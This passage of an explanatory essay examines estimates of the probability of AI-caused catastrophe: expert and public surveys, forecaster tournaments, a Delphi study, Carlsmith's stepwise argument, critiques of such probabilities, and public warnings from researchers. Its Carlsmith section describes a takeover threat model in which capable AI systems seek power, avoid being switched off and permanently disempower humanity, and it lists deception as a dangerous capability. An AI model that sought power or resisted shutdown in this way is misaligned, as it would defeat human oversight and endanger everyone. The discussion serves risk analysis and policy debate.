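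Grace also acknowledges that the questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment, and that some evidence suggests respondents gave little of their probability to literal extinction. A headline that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of human extinction therefore overstates what they said.

#### The edition published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest edition in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, gives the details. The researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. They analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

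The median doubled in a year because a small shift in answers moved it from one round number to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across the three extinction questions together, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent in 2023.

These answers also predate the events that made the subject front-page news in 2026. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it probably under-represents people at the frontier companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws its names from. Since the people closest to the newest models may be more or less worried than their colleagues, nobody can tell which way this biases the result.

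The same survey shows that P(doom) is only loosely connected to support for slowing down. When asked which speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of respondents chose slower than today, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent faster. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent. In the 2023 version of the question, respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race can't explain why so many wanted progress to continue at its current speed or faster.

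In 2023, 55 per cent of the researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently believe this and still put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, because she may think that most people are worried about the wrong things.

### Forecasters and expert panels

Skill in AI research doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored contests. Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities that its participants assigned to AI causing human extinction by 2100:

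| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

These groups were small, with 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks combined, and 15 general experts. Even so, the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differed about eightfold for the same event over the same period. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to remove more than all of the risk the superforecasters estimated to save as many lives as it lost. It would have to remove about a quarter of the risk the AI experts estimated.

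Self-selection among experts may explain part of the gap. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to make a career of studying that danger, so a panel of existential risk experts will include many who were worried before they knew much about it. Experts may also be more worried because they know more, and the medians don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found a very large wording effect, which AI Impacts describes in its *FAQ*. The institute showed one group examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn 5 per cent into roughly one in 20 million.

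If the same thing happened to AI researchers, their 5 per cent would mean very little. Grace doubts that it happens to them. She knows of only one study that found the effect, and someone who believed the chance was one in a million but wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. If reflection corrected the error, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should also give much lower figures than those who haven't, but their figures are similar or slightly higher. It is also unclear which way of asking gives more accurate answers.

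More recent forecasts concern smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. If these superforecasters are like those who thought extinction unlikely in 2022, the earlier group did not expect AI to be harmless in general. But many plane crashes kill more than 50 people, so these forecasts are almost no use for estimating P(doom).

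### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, drawn from academia, industry, government and civil society.

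The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. These thresholds are far from equal, since a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion without threatening anyone's way of life outside the region it hits. Saeri and colleagues noted that an expert may also have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

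If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Among the leading risks, dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest estimate at 21.5 per cent, while competition between developers was at 16.6 per cent. With practical safeguards, only five risks remained above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

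These figures can't simply be added together, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI that helped terrorists design a virus could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, and competition might have led its developer to release it too early. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be 85 per cent. With overlapping risks, the experts' answers imply only that the chance of some AI catastrophe, by their broad definition, is at least 21.5 per cent within five years.

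The study is most useful to the debate about pacing because the experts considered two futures. They expected practical safeguards to lower every risk, which supports Amodei's view that the probability depends on what people do. They did not expect those safeguards to make the risks very small.

### Audiences and the public

The highest average in any of these studies came from the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent before the talk and 56.9 per cent after it.

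Kestin and Soares used the first AI Impacts question but told people to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which should raise the answers. Respondents also had to choose one of seven ranges, and the analysis counted the lowest, "under 5%", as 2.5 per cent. Anyone who thought the chance was one in a million therefore made the mean higher than their actual estimate would have.

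Self-selection probably matters most. People who go to an evening lecture with that title are more likely than others to take its claim seriously. The starting figure of 50.5 per cent, three times the AI researchers' mean, is therefore weak evidence of what people who did not attend believe.

The change during the evening is more informative, because it compares each person's estimates before and after the event. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. An hour with an eloquent speaker and a moderator who raised counterarguments can evidently change a newcomer's P(doom) a good deal, although some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker even in an anonymous poll.

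Surveys of the general public use words more often than numbers to describe likelihood. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That figure is the share of respondents who gave those answers, not a probability of doom. Respondents may also differ on whether "somewhat likely" means a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a 60 per cent chance.

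A question can also be worded so that nearly anyone could agree. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could agree with that, since a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is a major risk.

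### Language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, without giving them access to the web. The median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70.

Kauk concluded that the models' closely matching answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Counting the 241 answers as 241 separate opinions would therefore be misleading. Developers train the models on much of the same text, including published surveys and articles about P(doom), and then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. In their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities 18 per cent of the time.

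The estimate from a typical model rose from 7 per cent among the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent among the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, but newer models also tend to be more capable, and they gave no higher estimates than older ones. The results therefore don't clearly show that more capable models give higher estimates.

### Named individuals

Several researchers at the leading companies gave their own estimates after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of these estimates. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton gave his latest estimate to the BBC.

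| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade | None stated | September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | None stated | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | Cited October 2026 |
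| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |

Others describe the risk in words instead of giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A "meaningful risk" could be a probability of 2 per cent or 30 per cent.

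The people in the table are not a representative sample. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it.

The figures may also be closer together than they look. Williams's 70 per cent applies only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If he thought there was an 85 per cent chance of regulation or a slowdown in time, and that either would remove the danger, his overall probability would be about 10 per cent. Hinton's new figure is compatible with his earlier 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years if he thinks most of the danger will come in the first decade.

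No such adjustment can reconcile Hubinger's estimate with that of the superforecasters of 2022. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent over most of a century. The estimate for the longer period should be higher, so they disagree about the risk itself, unless four years of progress in AI have changed the superforecasters' minds.

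## Whether such probabilities can be trusted or used

A government that wanted to act on either Hubinger's estimate or the superforecasters' would need a way to tell which deserved more trust. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is none. They don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or companies using the forecasts privately, but they object to governments using them, because a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people they affect. If it forbids a company to publish its model's weights because of a 10 per cent risk, the company can reasonably ask where the 10 per cent came from.

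Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic of a probability by citing past frequencies, by deducing it from a model of the world, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They reject all three for extinction caused by AI.

### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

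Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, showed how much the estimate depends on which past events are used for comparison. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has wiped it out. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, and the older one has disappeared each time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of times something happened, adds two to the number of opportunities, and divides the first by the second. This gives a risk of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, based on the inventions, and 13/14, or about 93 per cent, based on the species.

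Earlier inventions and the extinctions of older human species are both poor comparisons for estimating the probability of doom from AI. No earlier invention could make its own plans, and we could not have survived to record one that killed everyone. Older human species didn't design their successors, whereas developers control much of how they build AI, and those successors may not have caused all of the extinctions.

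Extrapolating from smaller disasters doesn't help estimate the probability of doom. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal noted that AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, too few to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe current AI, but people are worried about future systems.

The best reply is that governments already prepare for dangers with weak reference classes. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 per cent. Estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one differed tenfold between two groups of skilled forecasters. Yet nobody thinks governments should disregard nuclear war until forecasters agree. This is a good reason not to exclude AI risk from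 policy, but it doesn't make any estimate of that risk more accurate, and those estimates differ by much more than tenfold.

### Deduction from a model

Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can calculate roughly what size of asteroid would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the risk depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies do.

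The best-known substitute is an argument broken into steps, with a probability for each. Joseph Carlsmith made one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Such a system might seek power because money, computing power and not being switched off help with almost any goal. Carlsmith asked how likely this was to end in catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

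| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
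| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Raising just the two 40 per cent figures to 60 would more than double the original total, to 11.6 per cent.

Multiplication magnifies small differences of opinion. The next table shows the result when a person gives the same probability to all six premises.

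| Probability of each premise | Probability that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

If one person gives every premise 80 per cent and another gives every premise 60 per cent, they agree that each step is more likely than not, yet their totals differ more than fivefold. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values he found plausible. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

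#### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find it hard to imagine that they are. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and three later premises each have a 90 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each premise has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5 per cent. But the premises tend to be true together, so the chance that all three are true is actually 36.5 per cent.

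An author can also push the overall probability down just by adding premises, because people rarely give any premise 99 per cent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the same argument differently, treating misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. Carlsmith checked his result by compressing the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He warned that this was weak reassurance because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

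Carlsmith's premises also leave out some ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a dictator using obedient AI to seize permanent power, so his total is a lower bound even if every figure in it is right. He would have added only a percentage point or two for power-seeking by AI that didn't fit his premises, and he made no estimate for dangers that don't involve it.

#### Whether it overstates the risk

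People are also reluctant to give very low probabilities. If a premise has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true and a cautious analyst gives it 10 per cent, the final estimate will be a hundred times too high. A detailed story can also make each step seem more plausible than it is, and Carlsmith worried that specific visions of the future like his are usually wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

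Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, raised a different objection, that when the premises are very uncertain, a few pessimistic combinations can dominate the average. His best estimate was 1.6 per cent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. This matters less than it seems to. If there is a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a one-in-ten chance that it is 50 per cent, the risk is probably 1 per cent, but, as with the surveys, the average of 5.9 per cent is the better guide to expected deaths. Bates's point does show how valuable it would be to find out the true risk.

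Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that superforecasters later assessed his premises and put the overall probability at 1 per cent. They gave a 5 per cent chance that the damage would grow into humanity's permanent loss of power, compared with his 40 per cent. He moved only somewhat towards their view. They also gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a human across most tasks, by 2070, and a 6 per cent chance that AGI would then escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 per cent, more than twice their 1 per cent estimate from the six premises, although the later date of 2200 may explain the gap.

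Carlsmith's method shows where people disagree, but it does not supply the missing theory, because every number in it is still a judgement. Officials who distrust both totals can still see that much depends on whether people could contain an AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and can work on that problem.

### Judgement and track records

Forecasters who can't explain a number might still earn trust with a good record. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Tournaments combine calibration and precision in a single score. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better on both measures.

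| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

A forecaster who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen is barely penalised, even if the true chance was one in a million and the forecast was 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. They calculated that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better. They concluded that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

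That conclusion is too strong. They need so many forecasts because the forecasters answer different questions, mostly about events that aren't rare, so luck affects the scores more than the small difference in skill does. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either score. Counting how many of the events happen can require even fewer. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none of them will happen, but there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that if her forecasts were right.

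People can detect exaggerated probability estimates for rare events, such as bank failures or coups, when they have hundreds of cases to count. To extend that test to AI, they would have to assume that a forecaster who judges coups well also judges AI extinction well, which raises the reference class problem again.

There are other reasons why skill at one-year questions may not carry over to questions about the whole century. Over one year, a forecaster can do well by expecting most things to stay as they are, but that is a bad guide to the rest of the century. She also learns from her mistakes within months. Sarma and colleagues found that even the more developed field of forecasting when AGI will arrive has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and even survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better.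 If one person gives extinction this century a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent, survival is only 1.24 times as probable on the first view (99 divided by 80).

Some tournaments avoid the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's estimates. This worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, but it can't expose a mistake that the whole group shares. In the 2022 tournament, participants could earn money by persuading others, but months of debate didn't produce agreement, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

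Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the numbers are too high. They point to self-selection among experts and say that a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which discourages very low answers. They deliberately left out reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it doesn't help determine whether an estimate is too high. One reason for underestimation is that AI companies' employees often own shares in them, which gives them a financial reason to play down the danger.

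A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating probabilities lets others track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities can complement scenario planning. Vaguely worded predictions can't be checked this way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find some probabilities more reasonable than others. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15 per cent, they wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist.

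### Treating the unknown as safe

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it doesn't follow that the risk is low. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people should "take the plunge" with AI because nobody can foresee its effects, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He argues that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, nobody would consider it safe just because its purpose was unknown.

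Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But listing a hundred things the aliens might want doesn't make the chance of their killing us 1 per cent, because we have no reason to think the hundred are equally likely. The same objection applies to Alexander's own claim that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. Ignorance alone does not imply any particular number. If we divided the future into extinction, survival under AI's control and survival under human control, and gave each an equal share, extinction would get a third.

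Cowen also argued, more persuasively, that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so people who argue about AI for long enough tend to become pessimistic. That is a reason to distrust high estimates, but it doesn't show that the true figure is low. As a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* observed, radical uncertainty about AI's safety should move optimists and pessimists toward each other.

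AI Futures Project compares this attitude to that of the people Cowen called "base-raters" in March 2020, who doubted that Covid-19 would become a disaster because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The base-raters were wrong, but one example proves little, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in this simple form. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay replied that they can't be confident of this if the risk is as hard to estimate as they claim. The reader is right, because a claim that a policy raises the risk is also an estimate.

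Their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on a probability estimate. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that a company can build superintelligence safely, and a company that acts on that belief exposes everyone else to the danger. The requirement to justify such beliefs to others may therefore count against the company as much as against the state.

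### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Some people argue that extinction would be so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering its probability by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the possible reward is infinite.

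Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can support almost any policy. A slowdown might lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, or raise it by as much by letting a less careful country take the lead. Nobody can tell which of these tiny effects are real, and the stakes make both look important. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, the calculation gives no reason to prefer a policy that leaves a 1 per cent risk over one that leaves 50 per cent, because both have an infinite expected loss.

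One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, perhaps one in a million. But any cutoff is arbitrary, and a person could dismiss a large danger by dividing it into many small ones, each below the cutoff. Another remedy is to treat extinction as extremely, but not infinitely, bad. The break-even rule for a delay can do this by including only the people alive today.

Most published estimates are not tiny. Insuring a home against fire isn't considered a Pascal's wager, even though the chance of a fire is well under 1 per cent a year. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies means an expected 82 million deaths among people now alive, which is serious even without counting future generations. The main difficulty is that forecasters disagree about whether the probability is 1 per cent or far lower.

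### Tolerable risk for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a limit on risk, then require operators to show that they meet it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as generally intolerable for members of the public, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

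Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. If we spread the estimates evenly over their periods, the superforecasters' median from 2022 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, just inside the British limit but well above the broadly acceptable level. The AI experts' median comes to about 1 in 2,600, and Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent in a decade comes to 1 in 95.

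Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Under the British guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed 8.2 billion people would be about 1 in 820 billion a year. The rule wasn't designed for extinction, but even the superforecasters' estimate is about 40 million times that limit.

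American and European aviation rules require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. Three independent systems that each fail once in a thousand hours will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a single fault can disable all three once in 100,000 hours, the real risk is about 10,000 times higher. Linked premises can cause the same kind of error in Carlsmith's calculation, but aviation engineers can measure how often the parts fail.

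Even good engineering models can be misleading. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 years.

An AI company can't show that its next model meets any of these limits. Under the rules for aircraft, the company therefore couldn't release the model, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would make the regulator prove the danger before restricting it. Applying the aircraft rules to AI would also ignore the people it might save, because those rules set a limit on risk alone.

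### Policies for a range of probabilities

Governments can also choose policies that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures, although it expects superintelligence much sooner than they do.

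Choosing between policies that help only in some futures is harder. Requiring licences to build powerful AI, or banning open-weight models, might help contain a superintelligence. If none is coming, these policies would mainly reduce competition and make more of the world depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone.

Three invented policies show how the choice depends on the risk. The first does nothing. The second is an inspection scheme that removes a tenth of the risk and delays the benefits of AI by a week. The third is a slowdown that removes three-tenths of the risk and delays the benefits by a year. The table gives each policy's net gain in percentage points of risk, after subtracting the harm from the delay, assuming AI would otherwise prevent every death.

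| Risk of catastrophe | Do nothing | Inspection | One-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −0.004 | −0.70 |
| 1% | 0 | +0.09 | −0.43 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.99 | +2.27 |

Choosing a policy that works across a range of probabilities still requires somebody to decide which probabilities to include. Inspection seems the safest choice because it is nearly harmless if the risk is low and helpful if it is high. Some decision theorists would instead choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best available. This rule favours the slowdown, which could fall at most 0.70 points short of the best policy, while inspection could fall 1.28 points short. If the range stopped at 1 per cent, the rule would favour inspection.

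A government might do better to start with inspection and slow AI development only if the evidence worsens. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials could then act on something they can measure instead of a disputed P(doom). The plan works only if the trigger comes early enough for officials to act, which depends on how fast AI advances once it does much of the research itself.

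## What would make a warning hyperbole, and how the numbers are used in public

People who call warnings about AI hyperbole mean that the warnings claim more than the evidence supports. In ordinary speech, hyperbole is an exaggeration that nobody is supposed to take literally, such as saying that a suitcase weighs a ton. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, by contrast, did want readers to take his 10 per cent estimate literally.

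A warning can exaggerate in several ways. It can overstate the probability of a disaster, or say that a real danger will arrive sooner than it will. It can overstate the harm, for example by predicting everyone's death from something that would kill a million people. The speaker can also overstate how much he knows by presenting a guess as a calculation. Honest people make all of these mistakes. Insincerity is a separate fault, because someone who doesn't believe his own warning may still be right by accident.

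A warning can be exaggerated in several ways, and each needs its own test. If the speaker gave a date, we can wait to see whether he put the danger too near. To judge severity, we can ask how the harm would spread from its first victims to everyone else, and to judge certainty, how the speaker arrived at his number. To judge sincerity, we can look at whether people act on their own warning when that means giving something up. Probability is the hardest to test. If a surgeon tells a patient that an operation carries a 10 per cent risk of death, the patient's survival doesn't show that the surgeon exaggerated.

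### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

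Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared the race would force it to cut corners later. He wanted companies and countries to coordinate, and suggested this might require a temporary halt to making models more capable.

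Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe. He gave no probability, and his word "could" is compatible with any figure above zero. An anonymous survey of the companies' staff could check the claim at any time, provided that it asked for a probability and a date. Hubinger's public reply only partly supports the claim. He wrote that Coxon was correct, but his own estimate of more than 10 per cent covers the next ten years, and Coxon's period ends about six years sooner.

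Coxon also predicted that superhuman systems would soon be able to hack anything and revolutionise any field overnight, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, thought he was exaggerating what AI would do "anytime soon". But in the same comment, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Marcus therefore objected only to how soon Coxon expected the danger. "Soon" is too vague for later events to show which of them is right.

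In the same thread, Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose careful words in public but express fear in private. If so, their public warnings understate what they believe. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus for its stock-market flotation that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). This is weak confirmation, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

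### Christiano on the next six months

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the day after Coxon resigned. In November he said, speaking for himself, that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this timing an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away.

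It will be clear by May 2027 whether the disaster happens, but much less clear whether Christiano exaggerated, because he didn't say how large a reasonable chance is. His earlier figures give some idea. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. A constant 4 per cent a year would give only 11.5 per cent over three, so he must have expected the risk to rise, to roughly 6 per cent a year in the second and third years.

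By November he had also raised his estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating, from one half to about two-thirds. If the whole danger depended on that acceleration and nothing else had changed, his one-year figure would rise from 4 to about 5.3 per cent. His language changed much more. In September he wrote of a "meaningful risk", in a statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In November he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government responses. He may have become more worried for other reasons, and a disaster that kills many people is a broader event than a loss of control. But he may also use "reasonable chance" to mean a probability of a few per cent, which few readers would guess.

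It would be unfair to accuse Christiano of overstating his certainty, because he told his audience in Toronto that he had no mathematical model and that any figure was a subjective opinion.

Another of his claims would be a better test, because researchers can check it in November 2027 whether or not anyone has died. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

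### Botnets and viruses

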